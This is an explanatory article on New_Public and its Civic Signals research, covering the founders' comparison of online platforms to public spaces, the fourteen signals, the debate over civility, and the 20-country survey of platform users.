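# New_Public and the Civic Signals research

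## How Civic Signals became New_Public

New_Public is an American nonprofit that studies and builds online spaces for public life. It grew out of Civic Signals, a research project that the activist and author Eli Pariser and the communication scholar Talia Stroud began in 2018. They wanted to know which qualities an online space needs to benefit the public, and in January 2021 they published a framework of fourteen, which they call signals. The organisation has since turned from research towards products, and it describes itself as a "nonprofit product studio" in a November 2026 job notice, *Head of Strategic Communications*. It has developed prototypes with public broadcasters, worked with the volunteers who run neighbourhood groups, and started a local social app, Roundabout.

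### The founders and their argument

Pariser came to the subject from online campaigning. He became executive director of the campaign group MoveOn.org in 2004, at 23, and co-founded another, Avaaz, two years later, according to re:publica's speaker biography, *Eli Pariser*. His 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* named the worry that personalised feeds mostly show people what they already believe. That worry is still disputed. Sceptics cite evidence that Facebook and Twitter expose people to a wider range of views than they would otherwise meet, as MediaWell's *‘Filter Bubble’ author Eli Pariser on why we need publicly owned social* notes. In 2012 Pariser co-founded Upworthy, a venture-funded site that used enticing headlines to promote socially worthwhile stories on Facebook. It drew an enormous audience, but Pariser later said in Nieman Lab's *Could social media support healthy online conversations?*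 (2024) that Facebook's ranking choices and the limits of a venture-backed business had held it back.

Stroud is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin and directs its Center for Media Engagement. She studies how people's politics influence which news outlets they choose. She had also studied reader comments at the New York Times and found that those with partisan or uncivil language got the most recommendations. If an algorithm promotes whatever gets recommended, these comments rise to the top.

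After the 2016 election, Pariser mostly heard people discuss how to make Facebook a little better, and he thought that question was too small. He wanted to start from the information and conversation a democracy needs and work backwards to the platforms. Stroud described the same frustration to the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman in August 2020, in *01 Talia Stroud, Civic Signals*, an episode of his podcast Reimagining the Internet. Platforms sell advertising, so they rank posts to hold attention, and the loudest and angriest posts hold it well. When critics complain, the companies play "whack-a-mole", responding to one scandal at a time.

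A site with no hate speech and no false news could still be a place where nobody meets anyone or gets anything done, because a list of things to remove doesn't describe what should remain. Pariser made this the starting point of a TED talk in July 2019, *What obligation do social media platforms have to the greater good?* He worried that people would call it success if Macedonian teenagers merely found it a little harder to publish false news.

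In Amara's transcript of the talk, he says that he and Stroud had first asked how Facebook or Twitter would rank content if the aim were democracy instead of clicks. They dropped that question because it treated the problem as one of information. They had come to think the problem was what happens when large groups of people get together, and the older idea of a *space* seemed more useful for that, since the same people behave differently in a bar and in a library.

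Pariser offered two findings in support. Softer furniture in classrooms raised participation by 42 percent, and neighbourhoods with parks had more social trust than those without, after researchers adjusted for socioeconomic factors. Both are weak evidence here. Pariser gave each study about a sentence, the furniture finding comes from classrooms rather than websites, and the park finding is a correlation, so trusting neighbourhoods may be better at getting parks built. In 2021 he described more relevant research, Nathan Matias's work on Reddit, in On the Media's *Imagining Our Social Media Future*. Some visitors to a forum saw its rules and others didn't. By Pariser's account, those who saw the rules were more likely to join in, especially women and people of colour.

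Pariser reasoned that if spaces shape behaviour, the people who plan cities should know how to shape them well. He drew on Jane Jacobs and her editor William H. Whyte, who watched streets and plazas to see where people stopped and talked. On this account, successful public places structure behaviour through physical design, such as fountains and playgrounds; through organised events, such as a concert; and through informal "mayors", who take charge of a spot and keep it clean and welcoming. The online counterparts are code, activities and moderation. Pariser criticises platforms for attending mostly to the code.

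The founders proposed designing and judging online spaces the way towns design and judge public ones, asking whether a product is "public-friendly" as well as user-friendly. The name Civic Signals comes from this idea. Stroud explained to Zuckerman that a like or a reply is a signal that is easy to count, but it only records one person's reaction to another person's post. She and Pariser looked instead for signs that a platform was doing something for society. In the published framework, "signal" came to mean the desirable quality itself.

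In this way of thinking, a digital public space is an online place open to a broad public and judged by what it does for that public. New_Public's *A New Year, A New Way of Meeting*, published just before the framework, says a flourishing one should welcome diverse publics and keep them safe, help people make sense of the world, connect them across distance and differences of power, and let them act together. Ownership isn't part of the definition, so Facebook can qualify as a digital public space even if it serves the public badly.

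### How far the comparison with physical space goes

Two parts of the comparison hold up well: many strangers do share these sites, and a site's design does affect how they treat one another. Zuckerman told Stroud that a church, a pool hall and a library are all public places, each with its own equipment and idea of acceptable talk, while Facebook tries to be one room for every kind of conversation. Pariser similarly thought that people behave well on LinkedIn because it feels like a workplace, and he likened Twitter to a vast hall without walls whose owner earns more as the noise rises.

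The comparison between platforms and public spaces is weakest on ownership. Pariser acknowledged in the TED talk that if Twitter is a city, a few people own it and run it for financial return. *Public Spaces, Private Failures*, by the design historian Celine Nguyen, describes a session in which the artist and technologist Xiaowei Wang asked whether these supposed public squares are "actually private shopping malls". The writer Cory Doctorow went further at the same event, saying that one can fix the internet or the platforms but not both, since every attempt to fix a platform gives it more power.

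That objection applied to what the founders were doing. Stroud had told Zuckerman that they were keeping people inside the social media companies informed about the research and planned briefings at many of the major platforms. She thought publishing how each platform performed would add some pressure. Pariser was already leaning towards new institutions instead, and the organisation has mostly followed him. By 2024 he was describing Upworthy to Nieman Lab as an attempt to work within the existing system, and New_Public as a project for people who think "we need some new systems".

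His fullest case for those new systems is an essay in Wired, *To Mend a Broken Internet, Create Online Parks* (2020). In 1846 New York had no public parks, only walled pleasure gardens for people who could pay, and Walt Whitman used the front page of the newspaper he edited to campaign for one in Brooklyn that would admit everybody. Pariser sees today's platforms as the pleasure gardens. They are open to all, but the owner sets the rules. He finds three faults in venture-backed companies as keepers of public space:

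- They need fast growth, so they remove friction, whereas a public place does its work by making people run into others they would normally avoid.
- Fast growth favours leaders who decide quickly and alone, and such leaders miss harms that never touch them. Pariser's example is the long harassment of women and people of colour on Twitter.
- Public places need constant care from skilled people, and the cost of that care rises with the number of visitors.

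The third seems to me the strongest, though it applies to any owner with a budget. Pariser illustrated it for On the Media with a librarian who spends half an hour helping someone through an unemployment form. A manager who wanted a more profitable library would cut that help. Pariser doesn't want private spaces to disappear, just as he doesn't want towns without cafés. He claims that private platforms alone will never meet the need, and that public money should pay for part of the rest, perhaps from a tax on targeted advertising. The essay also asserts that no community has ever survived on private entities alone, but it gives no support for this very large historical claim, and the argument doesn't need it.

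Place is a second problem for the comparison between platforms and parks. A park serves the people who can walk to it. *Cyberspace as the New Public Domain?*, a scholarly chapter on cities and digital media, points out that online media let people do more in a given time regardless of distance, which challenges the habit of planning by territory. A platform has no neighbourhood whose residents could turn up at a board meeting. The founders' answer has changed since 2019, when Pariser took heart from cities, where millions of very different people manage to live close together. By 2024 he was telling Nieman Lab that good moderation or conversation among billions is impossible, and his colleague Deepti Doshi called the "global town square" an oxymoron. They now want something closer to a real town square, which makes the comparison work but abandons most of what it was supposed to cover. Brooke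 Gladstone had anticipated this when she interviewed Pariser for On the Media and remarked that nobody can scale up Vermont to the size of the United States. He replied that workable local communities have to come first.

He still holds the larger ambition. In a later Wired piece, he argued for many overlapping, connected public-service spaces, according to *Musk's Twitter Will Not Be the Town Square the World Needs*, a summary by the Luce Foundation, one of New_Public's funders. He kept the town-square metaphor in that piece because, he said, knowing how public spaces work in healthy communities helps people structure digital ones.

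A park has no equivalent of ranking, since nobody decides which visitors each newcomer will see first. Pariser came close to this difficulty when he told Gladstone about fire pits in a riverfront park in Memphis, which a local partnership installed to bring Black and white residents together. Families sit around the fire, nobody has to talk, and after a while the children start playing. Online, he said, the first thing you learn about a stranger is likely to be their most inflammatory belief. Gladstone said she had no idea how anyone could build a fire pit on the internet. Pariser suggested play and art, which is a start, but the fire works because people can be near each other in silence, and a feed shows only those who post.

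Ranking also involves choices that a town planner never faces. Stroud told Zuckerman that the hardest question in the project was which public issues a platform should bring forward, since different groups care about different ones. She and Pariser decided that a platform should surface the concerns of several major groups, and show them to people outside those groups too. This is a sensible answer, but it doesn't come from the comparison between platforms and parks.

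The last criticism concerns the use of squares and parks as the model of public space. Some academics had long objected that this overlooks the existence of many different publics. Architectural Record's *Big Brother Hitches a Ride with a Congestion Pricing Scheme* records the objection and answers that places of free access are still a foundation of civil liberty. Mona Sloane, a researcher at New York University, raised a version of it with the founders in 2021, saying that digital public space amplifies the inequities of physical public space. Nguyen, who otherwise admired their work, added that anyone borrowing from cities must also study redlining (the refusal of loans to Black neighbourhoods), disinvestment and gentrification.

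The founders largely accept this. When the project took its new name, it announced in the New_Public newsletter that physical spaces offer lessons "good and bad", and in the same issue contributor Kamal Sinclair wrote about the long fight over who may use the beaches of Los Angeles. After Sloane's remark, the organisation concluded in *Provocations for a Better Future* that no single space can suit everyone, though smaller ones can still connect people. I read this as a concession that leaves the comparison useful for generating design ideas, but any claim that a design works online needs evidence from online spaces.

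### Partners, money and leadership

Published founding dates for New_Public range from 2019 to 2023 because they refer to different events. In July 2019 Pariser said he had been working with Stroud "for the last year", which puts the start of the research in 2018. Nieman Lab dates the organisation's founding to 2019. Carnegie Corporation's grant record, *New_Public* (2024), gives 2022, which matches neither the start of the research nor the creation of the legal entity. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit tax filings, dates the legal entity to 2023.

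For its first years, Civic Signals was not a separate legal entity. It was a partnership between Stroud's center and the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC), a civic nonprofit, which announced the arrangement on its website around the start of 2020. NCoC was the project's fiscal sponsor, meaning it received and administered grants on its behalf. New America, a think tank in Washington, incubated the project.

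Pariser still called himself co-director of Civic Signals in Wired on 13 October 2020. Later that autumn, the project announced that it was becoming New_Public, which was at first the name of a magazine, a newsletter and a community. Both names remained in use for a while, and Civic Signals hosted the New_Public Festival online from 12 to 14 January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol. The political theorist Danielle Allen gave the keynote and argued that every space for discussion organizes power, so the only question is how. Stroud and Pariser released the fourteen signals, along with fourteen white papers, at a session on what flourishing online spaces have in common. Participants met on Zoom and Discord and could sign up for phone calls with strangers.

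The Omidyar Network paid for the international survey behind the framework. The Ford Foundation then gave $450,000 in core support for 2021 to 2023, and its grant record, *National Conference on Citizenship*, still lists the recipient project as "Civic Signals Project (aka New Public)". Nieman Lab lists the biggest funders in fiscal 2023 as the Walmart Foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, the Jennifer and Jonathan Allan Soros Foundation, the Henry Luce Foundation and the Open Society Foundations. The budget that year was about $4 million, and New_Public was aiming for $5 to 6 million in 2024, with 18 full-time staff. Doshi said it needed that much to compete with technology companies for engineers and designers. New_Public blames venture capital for the state of social media and depends on foundations instead, though Pariser had conceded in Wired that philanthropic money often comes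 with conditions.

Doshi joined both founders as co-director in April 2022. She had spent seven years at Facebook, where she led a team of 60 that supported the people who run Facebook groups. Some group leaders told her team they spent 20 to 60 hours a week on the job. They wanted better tools, but their requests kept losing out to projects that promised growth. In *Introducing our new Co-Director*, an interview with the newsletter's editor, Kramer, she said she had come to help turn a research organisation into one that also builds products.

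New_Public is now an independent US 501(c)(3) charity with the legal name New Public, Inc., according to Siviq's extracts from its tax filing. It had left its fiscal sponsor by July 2024, and the grant records are consistent with that timing. Ford's money went to the National Conference on Citizenship until October 2023. The Rockefeller Foundation's *New_Public* lists a $250,000 grant under the organisation's own name, starting in August 2024, for the use of AI in civic engagement.

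Stroud gave up day-to-day leadership sometime in the same period. She was one of three co-directors in 2022, but by July 2024 Nieman Lab described her as a board member. Doshi was still co-director in November 2026, when she discussed a new programme for outside entrepreneurs in *Building an ecosystem for mission-driven founders* (Doshi, Brundrett and Kramer, 2026). Angelica Quicksey is managing director, and Pariser still interviews the finalists for senior jobs.

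## The fourteen signals and how they were derived

Stroud and Pariser's team spent about two years on the framework. They reviewed academic literature, interviewed experts, surveyed platform users in 20 countries, ran focus groups in five of those countries, and wrote a white paper on each signal. New_Public's accounts differ on the number of experts and on which step came first. The order matters because survey respondents can't add signals to a finished list.

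### How the team arrived at fourteen

Shortly before the release, New_Public wrote that the project had talked to "hundreds of experts" and had then used focus groups and the survey "to validate our findings". *Reintroducing the Signals*, a later New_Public newsletter, puts the number of experts at over 100. It describes the survey first, then the focus groups, and says that research partners also reviewed the literature and conducted interviews. Over 100 is probably the safer figure, because it also appears in Boing Boing's *New research on how to build better digital spaces* (2021), written by a former employee of Pariser's.

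The polling company YouGov collected the survey data in December 2019. According to New_Public's *New Report! Digital Platform Experiences During the Pandemic* (2021), the researchers took "our 14 signals" to users and asked how important each one was and how well the platforms delivered it, so on that account the list existed before the survey. Undark's *Researchers ask does enforcing civility stifle online debate* (2022) gives the same order, saying that the researchers used literature and expert interviews in the US and four other countries to identify the values, and then ran focus groups and the poll. The timing of the focus groups is less clear, because New_Public has put them both before and after the survey.

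The team's reading and interviews could lead it to drop a goal as well as add one. The project's slide deck, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Better Living Through Community*, lists several popular aims that the team questioned. It questioned civility because dominant groups often define it, and it worried less about polarisation than about dehumanisation and the lack of connection across groups. It also noted that mere contact with other groups doesn't make people more tolerant, that some information is worth more to citizens than the rest, and that some institutions don't deserve trust. Most of these aims survive in an altered form. For instance, the list has a signal for bridges between groups instead of "increase diversity".

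The deck also mentions participatory governance, in which users help run the space. The team called this important but outside the scope of the research. As a result, no signal covers who makes the rules, and a platform that its members govern gets credit for that only if the benefits show up under one of the signals.

The experts came from fields as different as social psychology and urban planning, and New_Public says they held a range of ideological views. They could suggest qualities that users would not think to ask for. But a scholar who has spent a career studying belonging is likely to think it matters, so the list partly depends on whom the team chose to interview.

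The team could have used its survey of more than 20,000 people to remove a signal that nobody cared about. It apparently removed none, if the fourteen it asked users about are the fourteen the founders published. Focus groups are more open because participants can raise topics that nobody asked about. The team held them in Brazil, Germany, Malaysia, South Africa and the United States, but none of these accounts names a signal that a focus group added or removed.

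The white papers came last, after users had rated the signals. They run to more than 400 pages, or about 30 per signal. In them, the team combines the survey data with academic research to make its case for each signal.

### The list

The questions in the table come from New_Public's guide to the framework, which has one for each signal, and are reproduced in Rosano's *The Signals*, a page in an online journal. The statements come from a later survey of Front Porch Forum, a network of moderated neighbourhood forums in Vermont. *Front Porch Forum* (Stroud, Murray and Graham, 2024) prints all fourteen statements without the signals' names, so the table matches each statement to a signal by meaning. New_Public's names for the signals are in quotation marks, and the other signals are described in plain words. Some questions are shortened.

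| Building block | Signal | Question | Statement that users rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome | "Invite everyone to participate" | Does everyone feel invited to participate? | I feel able to share my thoughts |
| Welcome | "Ensure people's safety" | Does the space guarantee users a safe experience? | I feel safe |
| Welcome | "Encourage the humanization of others" | Does the space encourage people to see others as human? | I feel like people treat each other humanely |
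| Welcome | Security of information | Can people express themselves without compromising their identity and data? | My information is secure |
| Connect | "Cultivate belonging" | Does the space cultivate a sense of belonging? | I feel connected to other people and groups |
| Connect | Bridges between groups | Does the space encourage fruitful connections between groups that aren't naturally alike? | I am likely to interact with people who are unlike me |
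| Connect | Local ties | Does the space strengthen people's ties to their local communities? | I feel connected to the local area where I live |
| Connect | Access to power | Can people make themselves heard by those in power? | I am likely to access people in power |
| Understand | Shared concerns | Can people bring shared concerns to the attention of society at large? | I am likely to get information about issues that concern me |
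| Understand | Reliable information | Is the information that people share reliable, factual and true? | I am likely to get reliable information |
| Understand | "Build civic competence" | Does the space build civic competence and encourage democratic participation? | I am likely to become a more informed citizen |
| Understand | Thoughtful conversation | Does the space promote thoughtful conversation and leave room for respectful disagreement? | I am likely to have thoughtful conversations |
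| Act | "Boost community resilience" | Does the space make a community more resilient under stress or adversity? | I am likely to get help recovering from a crisis in my community |
| Act | Civic action | Does the space help people take part in each other's lives and shape society? | I am likely to get involved in addressing society's problems |

Several statements are narrower than the questions beside them. A respondent can say she feels able to share her thoughts, but she can't know whether everyone feels invited. People who left a platform because of harassment aren't there to answer, and someone who believes false news will call it reliable.

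The gap between the question and the statement is widest for shared concerns. The question is about the attention of society at large, while the statement is about issues "that concern me". A feed that showed each user only their own interests would do well on the statement and badly on the question. Pariser warned about this kind of feed in *The Filter Bubble*.

The four blocks are a convenient way to group the signals, and others have grouped them differently. Partners in Democracy, an American organisation, adapted New_Public's concepts into a framework called "Connect, Learn, Act", according to a resource from Harvard's Ash Center. This framework has no separate heading for Welcome.

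### From a quality to a design

Each signal is supposed to lead to advice that designers can use, and safety is an example of the reasoning. New_Public calls safety part of a digital space's first responsibility, since people must feel "at a bare minimum, welcome and safe" before anything else can happen. The team interviewed Casey Fiesler, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, about this signal, and New_Public's *The case for integrity workers* quotes her answer. She argues that frequent harassment, hate speech, privacy violations and disinformation harm communities as well as individuals, and that some of the harm spreads beyond the platform. Reducing it also helps a platform keep its active users. Two of these harms, privacy violations and disinformation, have signals of their own, so the fourteen signals overlap.

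The same newsletter's practical advice is mostly about staff. Sahar Massachi, a former Facebook engineer who co-founded the Integrity Institute, a body for people who do this work, wants platforms to employ more "detectives". A detective might spend two weeks tracing a ring of abusive accounts and then tell the product team which loophole to close. Massachi says the usual obstacle is a test in which the company tries the safety change on a small share of users. If growth or engagement falls, even by an amount that isn't statistically significant, the change probably won't go ahead.

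In the Connect block, the signal for bridges between groups depends on the word "fruitful". The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in the 1950s that contact reduces prejudice under certain conditions, such as equal status and a common goal, which two strangers arguing under a news story lack. The deck's warning about mere contact fits this theory and sets a demanding standard for design. Showing people the concerns of groups they don't belong to, as Stroud has proposed, would only be a start. Even a hostile exchange with someone unlike you is an interaction, so the rated statement is much easier to satisfy.

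For the reliable information signal, in the Understand block, the researchers recommended that platforms label false information early, prioritize reputable sources and explain their fact-checking and moderation in depth, New_Public reported in 2021. Platforms that follow this advice need a way to decide which sources are reputable, and the deck had already stated that not every institution deserves trust. In-depth explanations at least let users check how the platform decided.

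Community resilience, in the Act block, has the most concrete example. In Kramer's July 2021 interview, *New_Public Co-director Talia Stroud on Researching Platforms*, Stroud said that many people want to help their neighbours and that platforms could do more to show them how. During hurricanes in Texas, some communities had used Google Sheets to collect information about what people needed. A shared spreadsheet suits this because requests stay in place until somebody deals with them, while in a feed newer posts soon push them out of view. But it can also expose the names and addresses of people in trouble, so Stroud asked for a method that was "safe, and secure" as well as creative. Users rated this signal less important than others even during the pandemic, and she thought platforms might be missing an opportunity.

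### Why civility is not on the list

Many people would expect civility to fall under thoughtful conversation. When the researchers described their project, people often suggested that platforms should measure and remove incivility. Gina Masullo, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who had studied the subject for years, told Undark that the team decided "pretty early on" that civility alone wasn't enough to support productive political talk. They also concluded that a healthy space would not always be civil.

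Masullo and her Civic Signals colleagues had set out their reasons in a 2019 commentary in the journal *Social Media + Society*. People disagree about what incivility is. Software can easily search for swear words, but only a small share of potentially uncivil posts contain any, and Masullo thinks racist or sexist speech is far worse than swearing. People who care about politics also get rude at times, so a platform that insists on good manners may suppress some of the argument that a democracy needs. People with power also tend to decide what is appropriate, and they can call a protest uncivil because it disturbs them.

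Research by Libby Hemphill, a professor at the University of Michigan, supports the first of these reasons. According to Undark, her team trained algorithms on posts from the white-nationalist website Stormfront and compared them with alt-right posts on Twitter and discussions on Reddit. White supremacists got past moderation by avoiding profanity and direct attacks, so a filter for rudeness would miss them even though it would catch an angry opponent. Human readers could still recognize them by their choice of words.

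The team still wanted platforms to act against threats and targeted harassment. For everything else, Masullo advised ranking "connective" posts higher, meaning posts that make an argument, in strong language if need be, without attacking other people. She expected uvcivil posts to get fewer views and shares as a result, and eventually to fade away. Undark also cites a reason to doubt this. A study of 1.3 million posts by members of Congress found that the rudest tweets drew eight times as many likes and ten times as many retweets as civil ones. Users mostly disapproved of such posts but shared them for entertainment. Ranking can reduce how many people see rude posts, but users may still find them entertaining.

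In *Ethics in Conversation*, Messina (2022) asks more of speakers, arguing that on matters of public importance they have reason to limit themselves to speech that engages rationally with what others have said, though stronger reasons can override this one. Doing so keeps the conversation calm. A person can accept this standard for themselves and still agree with Masullo that a platform shouldn't enforce it. Messina and Masullo disagree mainly about heated exchanges, which Messina wants to limit and Masullo considers a normal part of passionate debate.

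The argument about power is also a problem for the framework itself. If dominant groups can define "civil", they can also define "thoughtful", "respectful" and "humanely", all of which appear in the signals or the statements. The researchers' best reply is that they target harm rather than manners, because dehumanising someone is wrong whether or not the speaker swears. This makes the rule harder to abuse, but moderators still have to recognise dehumanisation, and the polite white supremacists Hemphill describes show how hard that can be.

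### When signals conflict

If a forum admits a man who harasses women, some of those women will soon leave, so safety and the invitation to everyone can't both be absolute. The natural reading is that the invitation covers everyone who will leave others safe, but somebody has to decide who that includes, and strict rules can drive out the same marginalised people the invitation was meant for. Even small gestures of welcome can appeal to some people and put off others. New_Public's *How Do We Make Our Digital Public Spaces Welcoming to All?* recommends captions on video calls, sharing one's pronouns and acknowledging Native land. Captions exclude nobody, but the other two practices will make some people feel at home and may lead others to think the space belongs to their political opponents.

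Belonging can work against bridges between groups. A shared dislike of outsiders unites a group very quickly, and a platform made of such groups could do very well on belonging. The network of small, connected spaces that New_Public has come to favour is one way to address this conflict. But it changes what one should judge, because a single neighbourhood forum might be healthy without building any bridges, as long as something else builds them.

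The conflict over identity came up in a showcase of new platforms at the 2021 festival. Michael Wood-Lewis, a co-founder of Front Porch Forum, said of his forums, "There is no anonymity", and compared them to a block party where everybody wears a name tag. New_Public reported that Esra'a Al Shafei, a Bahraini human rights activist who runs platforms for marginalised voices, took part anonymously and without video because she feared for her safety. Real names may help neighbours in Vermont treat one another as people, but in Bahrain they could get someone arrested. The question about security covers her case because it is about whether people can speak without compromising their identity. The rated statement, "My information is secure", doesn't cover it, since a Vermonter who posts under her own name could agree with that statement.

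The framework has no rule for deciding such cases. Stroud told Kramer that people across countries agree on the basics, but that the signals they consider most important vary by country and platform, which counts against any universal ranking. She also suspected that people may only have room for a certain number of important things, so one becomes more important as another becomes less so. New_Public gives Welcome some priority as the first responsibility, and treats action as following once a space has welcomed and connected people. But this order doesn't settle conflicts between signals in the same block, such as safety and invitation or humanization and security of information in Welcome, and belonging and bridges in Connect.

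Stroud and colleagues had to combine the signals in the Vermont study, so they took the plain average of all fourteen. Because each signal has equal weight, Act, which has two signals, counts half as much as each of the other blocks. On the study's five-point scale, a forum that scored 5 on thirteen signals and 1 on safety would average 4.7, even though people feel unsafe there. Such a high score is hard to reconcile with calling safety a bare minimum.

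The researchers had a statistical reason for averaging the answers, which had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88. Alpha measures how far the answers to a set of questions rise and fall together, with 1 as the maximum. With fourteen questions, however, an alpha of 0.88 requires an average correlation of only about 0.34 between pairs of questions. The signals can form a reliable scale even when their scores often differ, so a designer needs to see the separate scores.

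### From agreement to a healthy space

New_Public says it identified fourteen qualities that people around the world "agreed were important for digital public spaces", and it presents them as the qualities of a flourishing space. The second claim follows from the first only if the qualities that experts and users agree on are the ones that make a space healthy.

New_Public says the Act signals concern how online behaviour carries over into physical places and helps people become better informed and more involved citizens, which is a claim about effects. If "healthy" only meant "has what people value", the premise would be true by definition and a survey would be a good way to identify healthy qualities. But users can want bridges between groups, and be right to want them, without anyone knowing whether a platform that builds them makes its town more trusting. Testing that would require comparing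 communities with and without the quality, or changing a platform and observing the results.

Evidence of social media's effects would not settle which effects are desirable. The Loop's *The democratic purpose of social media* argues that this question is normative rather than empirical. A platform designed for protest gives ordinary citizens more power over policy, while one designed to collect and analyse their political views could mainly serve elites, even though both might inform people and connect them with government. Choosing between them requires an argument about what social media is for in a democracy, which the scholarly article *What Is Social Media's Place in Democracy?* sets out to develop.

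The researchers don't rely entirely on public agreement. Undark notes that Americans say in poll after poll that they are deeply concerned about incivility online, and the researchers still left civility off the list because they had arguments against including it. Those arguments may well be right, but if a good argument can overrule public opinion about civility, public opinion can't be what qualifies the fourteen signals, and each of them needs its own argument.

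## What users of the large platforms said

In December 2019, YouGov surveyed more than 20,000 people in 20 countries about how important each signal was and how well a platform performed on it. Their answers show what they want from a platform and whether they think they are getting it, but can't establish which signals belong on the list. The platforms included social networks such as Facebook, Reddit and LinkedIn, messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and the search engines Google, Yahoo and Bing.

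### Who counted as a superuser

Most of the published results describe superusers. Brandknew's *These 14 principles could help big platforms create healthier social media* defines a superuser of a platform as anyone who reported using it more than any other in its category. Someone who opens LinkedIn twice a month and uses no other social network is therefore a LinkedIn superuser, while someone who spends two hours a day on Instagram and three on Facebook is a superuser of Facebook only. *What social networks can learn from public spaces* (2021), by the technology journalist Casey Newton, puts the number of superusers at more than 10,000.

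Under this rule, the people judging each platform know it fairly well. The rule probably also makes the results more favorable, since anyone who disliked Facebook enough to leave is not among those judging it. But plenty of people stay on a network they dislike because their relatives are there, so superusers don't necessarily like the platform they are judging.

### Results by platform

Superusers mostly gave platforms high marks for their obvious strengths. Brandknew reports that LinkedIn and Twitter did relatively well on access to power, and Instagram on connection to other people and groups. Reddit did well on bringing different groups into contact and on thoughtful conversation, which its users also said they valued. Its forums have their own rules and volunteer moderators, who resemble the "mayors" in Pariser's account of public places, but we can't tell from the survey whether that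 is the reason.

According to Newton, users gave Facebook and Twitter low marks for reliable information and rated YouTube only about average, although YouTube's users considered reliable information important. No platform stood out for encouraging people to treat one another humanely, and Pariser singled out such encouragement as something the internet could use more of.

Pinterest and LinkedIn scored better than Facebook on security of information. Stroud attributed this to people sharing less sensitive data there. If she is right, a performance score partly measures how much users have at stake, and a company could improve its security score without protecting data any better if its users shared less.

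The two articles differ on Facebook. Newton writes that it ranked high on belonging and on inviting everyone to participate, and low on reliable information and safety. Brandknew reports that superusers gave Facebook its lowest ratings on security and belonging, two things they said they really valued. Both accounts could be true if Newton was comparing Facebook with other platforms and Brandknew was comparing Facebook's scores with each other. But belonging is unlikely to be Facebook's worst quality. When Stroud and colleagues surveyed Vermonters in 2023, Facebook scored highest of the fourteen qualities on feeling connected to other people and groups, and lowest on security. So Newton is probably right about belonging, and Brandknew about security.

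A low score is a concern when users also call the signal important, as with security on Facebook. Other low scores aren't necessarily faults. The researchers wrote that no healthy space prioritises all of the signals, and a search engine that does nothing for local ties may still be a good search engine.

Users who were younger, more educated or more conservative rated the platforms' performance lower. Yet people aged 18 to 34 were more likely than older people to say that platforms had improved their lives. Stroud thought that younger users find it harder to imagine life without these services.

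### The pandemic follow-up

In July 2020 the researchers questioned 3,368 of the original respondents again, in Brazil, Germany, Malaysia, South Africa and the United States. They focused on six platforms: Facebook, Facebook Messenger, Google, Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube. Questioning the same people twice is a good design because a change in the answers can't come from drawing a different sample, though it can still come from who drops out. If YouGov spread the first sample evenly over the 20 countries, about 5,000 of the original respondents lived in these five, and the 3,368 would be about two-thirds of them.

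Reported use of nearly every platform rose, with Snapchat the exception, but expectations hardly moved. New_Public listed the changes in importance among superusers of the six platforms:

- More of them wanted platforms to support communities after a crisis and to make people better-informed citizens.
- Fewer of them thought it important for platforms to help different groups interact, to keep information secure, or to give people a chance to help address society's problems.

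The largest change was the rise for crisis recovery, as one would expect in a pandemic. Stroud called the rise for informed citizens and the fall for security slight, and told Kramer it was hard to know what to make of the fall. Changes this small may be due to chance. Even a real change may not have been caused by the virus, since all the respondents lived through the same seven months and there was no comparison group unaffected by the pandemic.

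All 84 performance scores, one for each of fourteen signals on six platforms, were below 50 percent. The lowest that New_Public reported was 6 percent, the share of Facebook Messenger superusers who believed they could get help there recovering from a community crisis. At the high end, 48 percent of WhatsApp superusers felt connected to other people and groups. In its newsletter, New_Public called the first score "abysmal" and the second "nearly passing", and admitted that these judgments were subjective.

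Kramer asked Stroud whether every platform was therefore failing. She answered that the platforms had room to improve, but that a platform's users were never likely to all agree that it was doing a good job. Half is a natural threshold for a newsletter to use, but the framework doesn't define it as a passing score. The true figure behind the 48 percent score may also be half or higher. If 500 of the respondents were WhatsApp superusers, a plausible number, a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four points either way. But chance can't explain the pattern across all 84 scores, so the general finding holds.

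The 6 percent figure shows that hardly anyone thinks of Messenger as a place to get help in a crisis, but it doesn't measure how useful Messenger would be in one. People mostly use Messenger for private chats with people they already know, and someone who has never been through a flood doesn't know whether it would help in one. In their written answers, people said that technology had let them connect with friends and family in new and meaningful ways during the pandemic, which Stroud found very telling. They also worried about misinformation.

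### Do people in different countries want different things?

Stroud, Wilner and colleagues published their full analysis of this question more than six years after the survey. Their paper, *A cross-country examination of normative expectations of social media platforms*, appeared online in *New Media & Society* on July 14, 2026. It covers beliefs about what social media platforms ought to do, and uses the term "normative expectations" for what is here called importance.

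The researchers found that the country people live in has a small effect on what they consider important. The differences between users of different platforms are also small. Large national differences would be expected if expectations came mainly from local culture. The result is closer to what would be expected if global platforms had given everyone the same expectations, in which case there would be no national differences.

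This fits with what Stroud had told Kramer, that people agree on the basics but rank the signals differently from country to country. If 62 percent of people in one country called safety important and 60 percent said the same of reliable information, and the figures were reversed in another country, the top signal would differ even though opinions were nearly the same. The finding is a little harder to reconcile with the coverage in 2021, when Brandknew explained that users don't expect the same benefits from Google as from Pinterest. However, the new paper is about social media, and one would expect the largest differences to be between a search engine and a social network.

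When the researchers averaged the answers within each country, the countries formed clusters that most closely matched differences in individualism, the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's term for how far people in a society see themselves as separate individuals instead of members of a group. Clusters can appear even when effects are small, because averaging over a thousand or so people removes most individual variation and leaves the slight national tendency visible. Nationality is still a weak predictor of what any one person wants from a platform such as Instagram. The comparison also covers only 20 countries, and individualist countries tend to be richer, so income could account for some of the pattern.

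Platforms clustered by parent company and by what their features let people do. The clustering by parent company might occur because a company often copies features from one of its apps to another. People may also judge an app by its owner's reputation.

These results are good news for anyone who wants to use one framework in many countries, since a list drawn up by a mostly American project could easily have suited Americans best. But respondents chose from a preset list, and everything on it, such as safety, sounds desirable, which may explain some of the agreement across countries. People who agree that all fourteen things are good can still disagree about which to give up when two of them conflict.

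### An independent survey

*What do people want?* (2024), from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, provides a check from outside the project. In October 2024, the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 2,000 people for the institute in each of eight countries: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the UK and the US. Ipsos asked about types of platform, such as social media or search engines, rather than individual companies.

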